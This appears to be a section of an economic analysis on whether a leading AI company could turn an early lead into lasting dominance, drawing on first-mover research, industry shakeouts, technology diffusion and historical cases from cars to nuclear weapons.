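Most experiments need no patients, so machines can do more of the work. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The model designed batches of chemical mixtures, Ginkgo's machines prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. It tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method. It beat that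 method after three rounds, which took two months.

The machines saved a lot of labour: a technician who prepared 200 mixtures a day would need 180 working days for 36,000. But each of the first three rounds took nearly three weeks, while the model could design a batch in hours and such reactions usually finish within a day. People still had to prepare the ingredients and load them into the machines. This preparation and the scheduling around it probably limited the pace, and more staff and equipment could speed them up. The result covers only one protein, in a reaction that is unusually quick and easy to measure.

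When robots speed up experiments, checking the results can become the limit. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) went through the lab's X-ray data by hand and concluded that it had made no new materials, because the software had misread the patterns and many of the materials were already known. Chemists needed months to find out what the robots had produced.

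Ordinary laboratories could run into the same trouble. If AI makes it easier to think of hypotheses but no easier to test them, the list of untested ones will grow. A longer list is not always a bad sign, because researchers can choose the best ideas from it, and laboratories could shorten it by buying more equipment or hiring more technicians. An AI company that wanted to turn a short lead into discoveries could do so most quickly by renting existing laboratories, much as Anthropic rents SpaceX's chips. Few laboratories are highly automated, so the owners of those that are could charge high prices.

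## What happened to earlier leading firms?

Business schools used to teach that the first company in a market would usually keep its lead. An AI company would have to do this while it acquired factories and laboratories. Few people questioned the teaching before Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) critically reviewed the research behind it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

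### Reasons to go first, and reasons to wait

A first-mover advantage is any benefit, lasting or not, that a company gains from being early. Lieberman and Montgomery trace such advantages to three sources. The first is better technology, which a company can protect with patents or extend through practice. If unit costs fall by 20 percent each time a company's total past output doubles, a company that has made eight times as much as its rival has unit costs about half as high (0.8³ = 0.51). The second is scarce inputs that an early company can take, such as the best shop sites or, in AI, next year's memory chips. The third is switching costs, and they later added network effects as a fourth.

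Later entrants have advantages too. They can copy the pioneer, and they can wait to see which technology works and what customers want. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented invention for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60 percent of such inventions within four years. A new technology can also make the leader's experience worthless, and a successful company may respond slowly because the new product would take sales from its old one. Digital Equipment Corporation, a pioneer of the minicomputer, failed when customers moved to personal computers.

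AI models come in generations, and early leaders in other products that do so have a mixed record. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung stayed ahead through several generations of memory chips. It faced little competition at the start of each generation, and it spent the high early profits on developing the next one. Anthropic uses its margin on serving customers in much the same way. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that Europe's first providers of second-generation mobile phone service lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Technology and demand both change quickly in AI, and the same article cites research by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla that found pioneers do best when both change slowly.

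### Counting the pioneers that failed

Several studies in the 1980s found that pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets, far more than companies that entered late. Many of these studies used a database in which companies described their own history, and 52 percent of the companies claimed to have been among the pioneers. The database also left out companies that had gone out of business.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, relied instead on accounts written while each market was young. They read hundreds of articles and books, looking for neutral writers whose accounts a second source confirmed. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell a product, and compared pioneers with early leaders, the firms that sold the most when the market began to grow quickly. The table shows how both groups were doing around 1990 in the 36 product categories where Golder and Tellis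 could identify the pioneer.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Had stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still had the largest share | 11% | 53% |

The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19 percent. Counting the failures as zero lowers the average to 10 percent, which explains about half of the difference from the earlier studies. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest came from companies that wrongly called themselves pioneers. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the real pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. In mainframe computers the gap was only two years. Remington Rand sold its first Univac in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

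Golder and Tellis attribute the early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources. That is plausible, but part of the contrast comes from how Golder and Tellis chose the groups, since a firm had to succeed to count as an early leader. The 53 percent is probably also too high, because 12 of the 36 categories came from a list of brands that had mostly kept their lead since 1923, and another seven had famous pioneers. In the other 17 categories, eight of the early leaders still led.

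OpenAI was arguably both a pioneer and an early leader. It began selling access to a large language model in 2020 and led the rapid growth that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022, then lost first place in sales to Anthropic in 2026. The typical pioneer in the post-war markets Golder and Tellis studied kept its lead for five years. However, whether a firm counts as a pioneer depends largely on how one defines the market. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copying machines, even though it was the first to sell a plain-paper copier. Similarly, OpenAI looks like a pioneer in chatbots but a very late entrant in answering questions online.

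Market share is also a poor predictor of profit. A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. This is bad for an investor who plans to hold a pioneer's shares for 30 years, but 12 years of higher profits might be enough for a company that wants to spend them on factories and land.

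### From 272 car makers to nine

American companies began selling cars in 1895. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) counts every company that sold cars to the public. Their number rose to 272 in 1909, then fell to nine by 1941, although the market had grown enormously. Economists call such a fall a shakeout. Ford and General Motors made 38 percent of American cars in 1911 and more than 60 percent in the 1920s. After 1930, they and Chrysler made over 80 percent.

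Klepper explains it with a model in which a company's profit for the year is

profit = (*p* − *c* + *a* × *g*(*r*)) × *q* − *r* − *m*.

Here *p* is the price of a car, *c* is what it costs to make one without new research, and *q* is the number the company sells. The company spends *r* on research, which saves *a* × *g*(*r*) on each car, where *a* measures how good the company is at research. The last term, *m*, is the cost of expanding that year.

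Suppose $1 million of research would save $10 a car. A company that sells 200,000 cars would save $2 million, while one that sells 20,000 would save only $200,000, less than the research costs. Large companies therefore do more research, make cars more cheaply and grow further. As they expand, the price of cars falls until newcomers cannot enter profitably and small companies start to leave. Starting early helps because fast growth is expensive, so a company needs years to become large.

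In this model, competitors copy every improvement after one period at no cost, yet the industry still ends up with a few large firms. This weakens the case that imitation alone will keep AI competitive. Followers can stay close to the leader in technology and still sell too little to fund their own research. Open-weight developers have avoided this so far because other businesses or national strategies support many of them.

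The survival records of 725 car companies fit Klepper's account. For about a company's first seven years, its chance of leaving the industry hardly depended on when it had entered. By age 15, companies that had entered by 1904 were 76 percent less likely to leave in a given year than those that had entered after 1909. All three eventual giants had roots in companies founded between 1901 and 1906, rather than in the first entrants of 1895.

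Successful car companies also trained their future competitors. Former employees of Olds, Buick, Cadillac and Ford founded 22 companies, which led to another 19. Anthropic fits this pattern, since its founders came from OpenAI. Ford's position within the leading group was less secure than the group itself. General Motors bought Chevrolet, a company founded by one of its former leaders, and used it to overtake Ford. A few companies can therefore dominate an industry while still competing for first place.

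A shakeout can follow soon after a period of rapid entry. Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, describe a surge that increased the number of American tyre makers by more than 80 percent. Five years later, in 1922, a severe shakeout began. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that most industries go through a shakeout and that it tends to come sooner where technology advances quickly. The OECD found rapid growth in the number of companies developing language models, but the industry could still be close to its peak. A shakeout may already have begun at the frontier, where start-ups such as Inflection gave up in 2024.

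There are exceptions, such as lasers. Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* contrasts them with cars, tyres, penicillin and television, which had extreme shakeouts. The number of laser makers rose for decades because surgeons, factories and telephone companies needed different kinds of laser, and being good at making one kind gave a company little advantage in the others. AI could develop this way if specialised models beat general ones. At present, AI looks more like the car industry, because the same few general models lead in work as different as writing code and controlling robots.

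### A small chance of a very large prize

*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) uses a model to explain why hundreds of companies would enter a market with room for only a few. In the model, small companies enter mainly for the chance of becoming large. Each small company pays a fixed cost every year and has some chance of an innovation that lets it produce much more cheaply.

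Suppose a start-up loses $10 million a year and has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming a large company worth $1 billion. That chance is worth $20 million a year, so the start-up should carry on. Once two or three others have succeeded, becoming another large company might be worth only $400 million. The chance is then worth $8 million a year, less than the annual loss, and all the small companies should leave the industry at about the same time. If companies can earn something while they are small, they leave more gradually.

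Beraja and Buera use the model to study when a government should help small competitors. They find that if large companies have far lower costs than small ones, the government can wait to subsidise new entrants until the industry has become too concentrated. Earlier subsidies are unnecessary because start-ups are already entering in the hope of becoming large. If large and small companies have similar costs, the government should help from the start.

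To see which case AI resembles, Beraja and Buera compared the sizes of companies in 155 digital and AI industries, using American data on firms that had received venture capital. In the median industry, a company near the top of the size range was about 40 times as large as one near the bottom. The figure for car makers at the industry's peak was 33. They conclude that governments can wait longer with AI than they could have with cars. But their car data include only about 55 companies at the peak, while fuller records list about 275, and the missing ones were mostly small. Including them might well make the figure for cars higher than the one for AI.

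The advice to wait also assumes that the government can still act later. Beraja and Buera acknowledge that if a large company can drive out small ones, the government must promise to support rivals as soon as the first large company appears. In their model, no company can become too powerful for the government to restrain, but that is what people who expect a single AI winner fear. Waiting seems reasonable for an ordinary oligopoly, but it would be much riskier if automated research could turn a small lead into a large one within months.

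### Computers, search, cloud and chip machines

IBM kept its lead in mainframes because changing suppliers was expensive. In 1964 it announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs, and customers who moved to an incompatible machine had to rewrite their software. IBM had roughly 70 percent of the market in the late 1960s and is still the leading mainframe maker. It lost its lead in personal computers. It entered that market in 1981, six years after the pioneer MITS, and soon led it. To get there quickly, IBM used Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system, which both suppliers could also sell to other manufacturers. Makers of compatible machines took most of the business, and IBM sold its personal computer division in 2005. According to Beraja and Buera, Microsoft had about 90 percent of the operating system market within a decade.

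Google launched its search engine in 1998, after Yahoo! and AltaVista, and became the most popular in the early 2000s because its results were better. An American court later found that it handled about 80 percent of the country's searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. By then, records of what millions of people clicked on also helped it answer unusual searches, and it paid phone and browser makers to make it the default. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021. In 2024 the court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through such contracts.

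Amazon pioneered cloud computing and still leads the market, but has not taken all of it. It began renting out computing power in 2006 and had about 29 percent of the market in 2025. Microsoft had 20 percent and Google 13, although both started later. They could pay for data centres with profits from other businesses, and Microsoft already sold software to most large companies. Others could not keep up, including Hewlett-Packard, which closed its public cloud in 2016.

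ASML has no competitor in machines for printing the most advanced chips. It was founded in 1984 and spent years behind Nikon and Canon of Japan. It then worked for about two decades on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Chipmakers began mass production with these machines around 2019, by which time Nikon and Canon had given up on the technology. A new competitor would need years of development and its own specialised suppliers to enter a market of only a few dozen machines a year.

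| Leader | First to sell? | What protected the lead | Do AI providers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in mainframes | No | Customers' programs ran only on its machines | Partly, as agents become tied to companies' internal systems |
| Google in search | No | Default placement and data from users | Google and Microsoft control default settings; OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing | Amazon was | Heavy capital spending and the cost of moving | The spending, yes; most customers can still leave easily |
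| ASML in advanced chip printing | No | Decades of development that nobody else has completed | Not so far, since competitors match public models within months |

Frontier AI has most in common with cloud computing, which supports Amodei's forecast of three or four firms. It differs from ASML's business because a competitor can train on a model's answers, while nobody can learn to build ASML's machine by studying the chips it has printed. A provider could remove part of this difference by keeping its best model private.

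IBM's experience with personal computers should also worry Anthropic and OpenAI. IBM's suppliers, Intel and Microsoft, ended up with most of the profit, and the cloud companies that supply Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same.

### What a bust could do

A shakeout can also come suddenly, when investors stop funding losses. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that a bust like the one in American railroads could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

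In the late 19th century, American railroads borrowed heavily and laid more track than their traffic could fill. After the panic of 1893, companies that operated about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Their track remained, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined the failed companies into larger ones. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two thirds of American track.

AI companies with large computing commitments could get into similar trouble. If demand fell sharply, Anthropic, for example, might have to sell itself to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft. Antitrust authorities would find it hard to object, because American merger rules can excuse an otherwise harmful purchase if the company would fail without it and no other available buyer would harm competition less. A regulator that wanted to prevent such a sale would have to think about alternative buyers before the crisis.

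A bust could also help newcomers. After the telecoms crash of 2001, larger companies bought the weakened long-distance carriers AT&T and MCI, as Wheeler's argument would predict. But the crash also left so much cheap fibre-optic capacity that young companies such as YouTube could afford to send video over the internet. Cheap chips after an AI bust could similarly help open-weight developers. Chips become outdated within several years, though, while a railway line can last for generations, so these developers would have less time to benefit. The outcome would depend largely on who owned the data centres after the bust and whether they rented them to competitors.

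### Winners chosen in hindsight

IBM, Google, Amazon and ASML are familiar examples because they succeeded. Early leaders that did not last are just as easy to find. Netscape had most of the world's web browser users in the mid-1990s and hardly any ten years later. Nokia sold about half of all smartphones in 2007 and had sold its phone business to Microsoft by 2014. Cases like these can show how a company kept or lost its lead, but not how often either happens.

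A fairer test would list the leading companies early in many industries and then follow all of them. Golder and Tellis's study of early leaders comes closest. About half of those leaders kept their position, but the sample was mostly consumer goods. Klepper's records include the car companies that failed, but he chose an industry with one of the most extreme shakeouts on record. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" and that researchers still have no good way to account for the pioneers that disappeared.

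None of these companies sold a product that could do its own research. Computers have helped engineers design better computers since the 1960s, but people still did most of the inventing, and competitors could buy the same machines. In Klepper's model, a company's skill at research never changes. An AI provider whose models did the research could get better at it with each generation, so history may understate how far one AI company could pull ahead. But if its main competitors' models improved at research at the same pace, the result could still resemble the car industry, with a few large companies and very little room for anyone else.

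## What does the spread of earlier technologies suggest?

A new technology gives a country little economic power until people use it widely, and by then other countries may be using it too. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, mobile phones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

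### Earlier arrival, uneven use

In this research, the adoption lag is the time between a production method's first appearance anywhere in the world and its adoption in a particular country. Nobody recorded the first use of every technology in every country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from later figures. A country's use of a technology usually grows fastest just after adoption. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another with similar conditions, the first country probably adopted the technology more recently. In a 2008 draft with slightly different estimates, Comin and Hobijn used this method to date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method failed in about a third of cases, sometimes by placing adoption long before the technology was invented, and they left those cases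 out.

Adoption lags have shortened for two centuries. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, but those lags are counted from a 1954 solar cell and a 1973 prototype car, which came long before either technology was worth buying.

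A country that has adopted a technology may still use very little of it. If the only telephones are in the capital, a farmer elsewhere still has to walk to market to learn the price of grain. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how intensively countries used 25 technologies once they had them. Over 200 years, the delay before poor countries adopted a new technology moved closer to that of rich countries, but the gap in how intensively they used it widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about half as intensively as Western ones.

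Both gaps affect income, because people work with old methods until a technology arrives, and most continue to do so afterwards if their country uses it little. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three quarters of the increase. Late adoption was an important cause in the 19th century, and light use was the main cause in the 20th.

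Fink and colleagues find signs that the gap in intensity is now closing, but only for mobile networks. Developing countries have 135 percent of advanced countries' intensity for 4G, after an adjustment for income, but that figure counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. For the internet, measured by users, the figure is only about 44 percent. A new AI model can be on sale in most of the world within days, so its adoption lag could be close to zero, but the leading country could still pull ahead by using the model more.

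### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. According to History News Network's account of the paper, an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, although power stations had been running for almost 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy is similar to David's account.

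*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One large engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

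American manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery around 1883. Many began by putting a motor where the steam engine had been. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor turned the old shafts and belts for 1,200 looms. Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when they put a motor on every machine, because the machines no longer had to stand near a shaft. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and close one department for changes while the others kept running.

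Horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply that electric motors supplied about 5 percent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and around 80 percent in 1929. Productivity growth lagged behind the spread of electric motors. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) calculate that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

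Manufacturers had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after 1914. Electricity was also not the only cause of the gains of the 1920s. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real factory wages to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. The 40-year delay in adopting electric motors depended on how long buildings lasted and the price of power, so it is weak evidence of how long AI will take. An insurance company that reorganises around AI has to change its software, its job descriptions and perhaps its contracts, but it doesn't need a new building.

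### Access, use and reorganisation

Nearly every business with an internet connection can get AI, but far fewer use it regularly, and fewer still have reorganised their work around it. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any business function" instead of only in producing goods or services. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3 percent said yes to the new question that month, and 24.6 percent did in early October 2026. Most of the increase from 10 to 17 percent came from the change of question.

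Large firms are well ahead. Using the same survey, Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October. Later figures may not be comparable, because a presidential order has since led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions.

European figures are similar, though they cover only firms with at least ten employees. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share was 42 percent in Denmark and 5 percent in Romania, although the same models were on sale in both countries.

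Other measures of AI use give much higher numbers because they count different things. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, according to their executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025, though some may have done so without their employer's knowledge. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the underlying figure of 55.9 percent comes from the transaction data of the company Ramp, and the businesses in that data are not a random sample of American firms.

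These surveys give much less information about reorganisation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of American firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or accounting, so at most 8 percent of all firms used it in four or more. Two thirds of these AI-using firms used it only to assist with tasks. A firm could use AI in six functions and still do everything in the old order, as the Connecticut mill did with its motor, so the share of firms that had reorganised was probably below 8 percent.

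The effects were small too. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The survey predates most of 2026's improvements in AI agents, so its results may already understate AI's use and effects.

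### Britain's lead in industry

Britain industrialised first, and its lead lasted for decades. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated countries' shares of world manufacturing output.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2% | under 1% | 3% |
| 1830 | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 1860 | 20% | 7% | 5% |
| 1880 | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| 1900 | 19% | 24% | 13% |
| 1913 | 14% | 32% | 15% |

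Even at its peak, Britain made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and its share of total output was smaller still. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that this share only about tripled between 1700 and 1870, from 3 to 9 percent. Davidson's suggestion that the United States could reach 70 percent of world output assumes that it repeats an eightfold rise by Britain. If American output instead tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about half of the world total, the level Davidson thinks a country needs before it can pull ahead of the rest of the world on its own.

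Britain tried to keep its industrial methods from spreading abroad by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but these measures never fully worked. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines in Derbyshire, sailed to America in 1789 and had similar machines working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Later, British firms sold machines to foreign customers, and British investors paid for many of the railways that helped the United States grow.

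British manufacturing grew by more than half between 1880 and 1913, but manufacturing in the United States and Germany grew faster. Both countries had more people and did better in newer industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment. Meanwhile, Britain had used its wealth and navy to enlarge an empire that held about a quarter of the world's people by 1913. Its industrial lead therefore brought lasting control of territory, although Britain lost most of that territory within two decades of the Second World War.

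Followers can catch up faster when they make a determined effort. Comin and Hobijn estimate that in 1870 Japan's income per person was 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries, and that by 1980 it was 26 percent above the average. Income per person in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew by about 6 percent a year from 1960 to 1995, doubling every 12 years. In all five economies, the lag in adopting new technologies became much shorter. But even they needed decades to catch up in income, far longer than a competitor needs to match a leading AI model.

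### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The American lead in nuclear weapons was much shorter. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Two months earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. Soviet scientists had help from spies, especially Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. Their first bomb closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

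The United States tried to use its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed that an international agency control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union refused. Congress then banned sharing weapons information, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning. But the United States never forced the Soviet Union to leave eastern Europe or stop work on its own bomb.

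One reason is that the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of western Europe in a war, and most Americans wanted their soldiers home. A monopoly on a technology can end before the leader has produced enough of it to matter. An AI company can copy its best model much faster than the United States could make plutonium, but it would face a similar wait for factories and robots.

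### Ding's case for wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the whole economy. He disputes a common theory, focused on who invents first, that countries rise by dominating new, fast-growing industries while profits are high. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use but which take decades to raise productivity. He thinks the winner is the country that trains the most ordinary engineers and mechanics and connects them with industry.

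Ding compares three periods. In the first Industrial Revolution, France also had excellent inventors and scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could put iron machinery to work in many trades. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, while American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products from sewing machines to bicycles, and the United States became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japanese firms made about half of the world's computer chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to wider and faster use of computers across American industry.

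With only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of wide use from that of other advantages, especially size. By Maddison's estimates, American output per person was only about 8 percent higher than Britain's in 1913, but the United States had more than twice as many people. Much of its lead in total output therefore came from population. Ding could reply that size was not enough for China and India, whose shares of world manufacturing collapsed in the 19th century even though they had far more people than Britain. Even so, a large country that uses a technology widely will outgrow a small one that uses it equally well, so the American case is weaker evidence for Ding than it first appears.

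If Ding is right, the country with the best AI companies will not necessarily gain the most from AI. American providers could earn large fees from German manufacturers while the manufacturers, with better-trained engineers, gained even more. A provider's sales might also depend on how many customers know how to use its model.

### How AI could break the pattern

AI reaches users through wires and devices they already have. Electric motors took about 26 years to supply a quarter of American factories' power, while a quarter of American businesses were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But this comparison overstates how fast AI has spread, because the motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did, while a business counts as an AI user if it used AI for anything at all in a two-week period. A fairer comparison would use AI's share of all the work in those businesses,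 which is certainly far below a quarter.

AI might also help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write software that connects it to a company's records, read the manuals and teach the staff. Spending offers some support for this. Combined revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has been tripling each year, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about 40 percent in the 11 months to October 2026. Part of the revenue came from consumers and foreign customers, but many existing business users must be spending much more.

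There is no sign yet of a sudden rush among other firms. By Allen's figures, adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, when AI agents were much weaker, though that figure comes from the narrower question. Around the start of 2026, American firms' plans implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at no more than 20 percent through May. Firms had predicted their own use more accurately in early 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). They may delay using even a very capable agent while managers decide who will answer for its mistakes and which jobs will change.

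A leader can also restrict access to AI more easily than Britain could restrict access to spinning machines. Anyone who bought a machine could take it apart, and mechanics like Slater could memorise the design. An AI provider sells answers while keeping the model on its own computers, and it can cut off a country overnight. Anthropic restricted access in a milder way when it temporarily limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. However, competitors have published models only a few months behind the best public ones, and Forethought notes that an American ban on foreign sales could send customers to Chinese companies.

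A ban would also not increase use at home. Even with models three to six months older, firms in the excluded countries could gain more than American firms by using them better. That would change if automated research made progress so fast that a six-month-old model was nearly useless by comparison.
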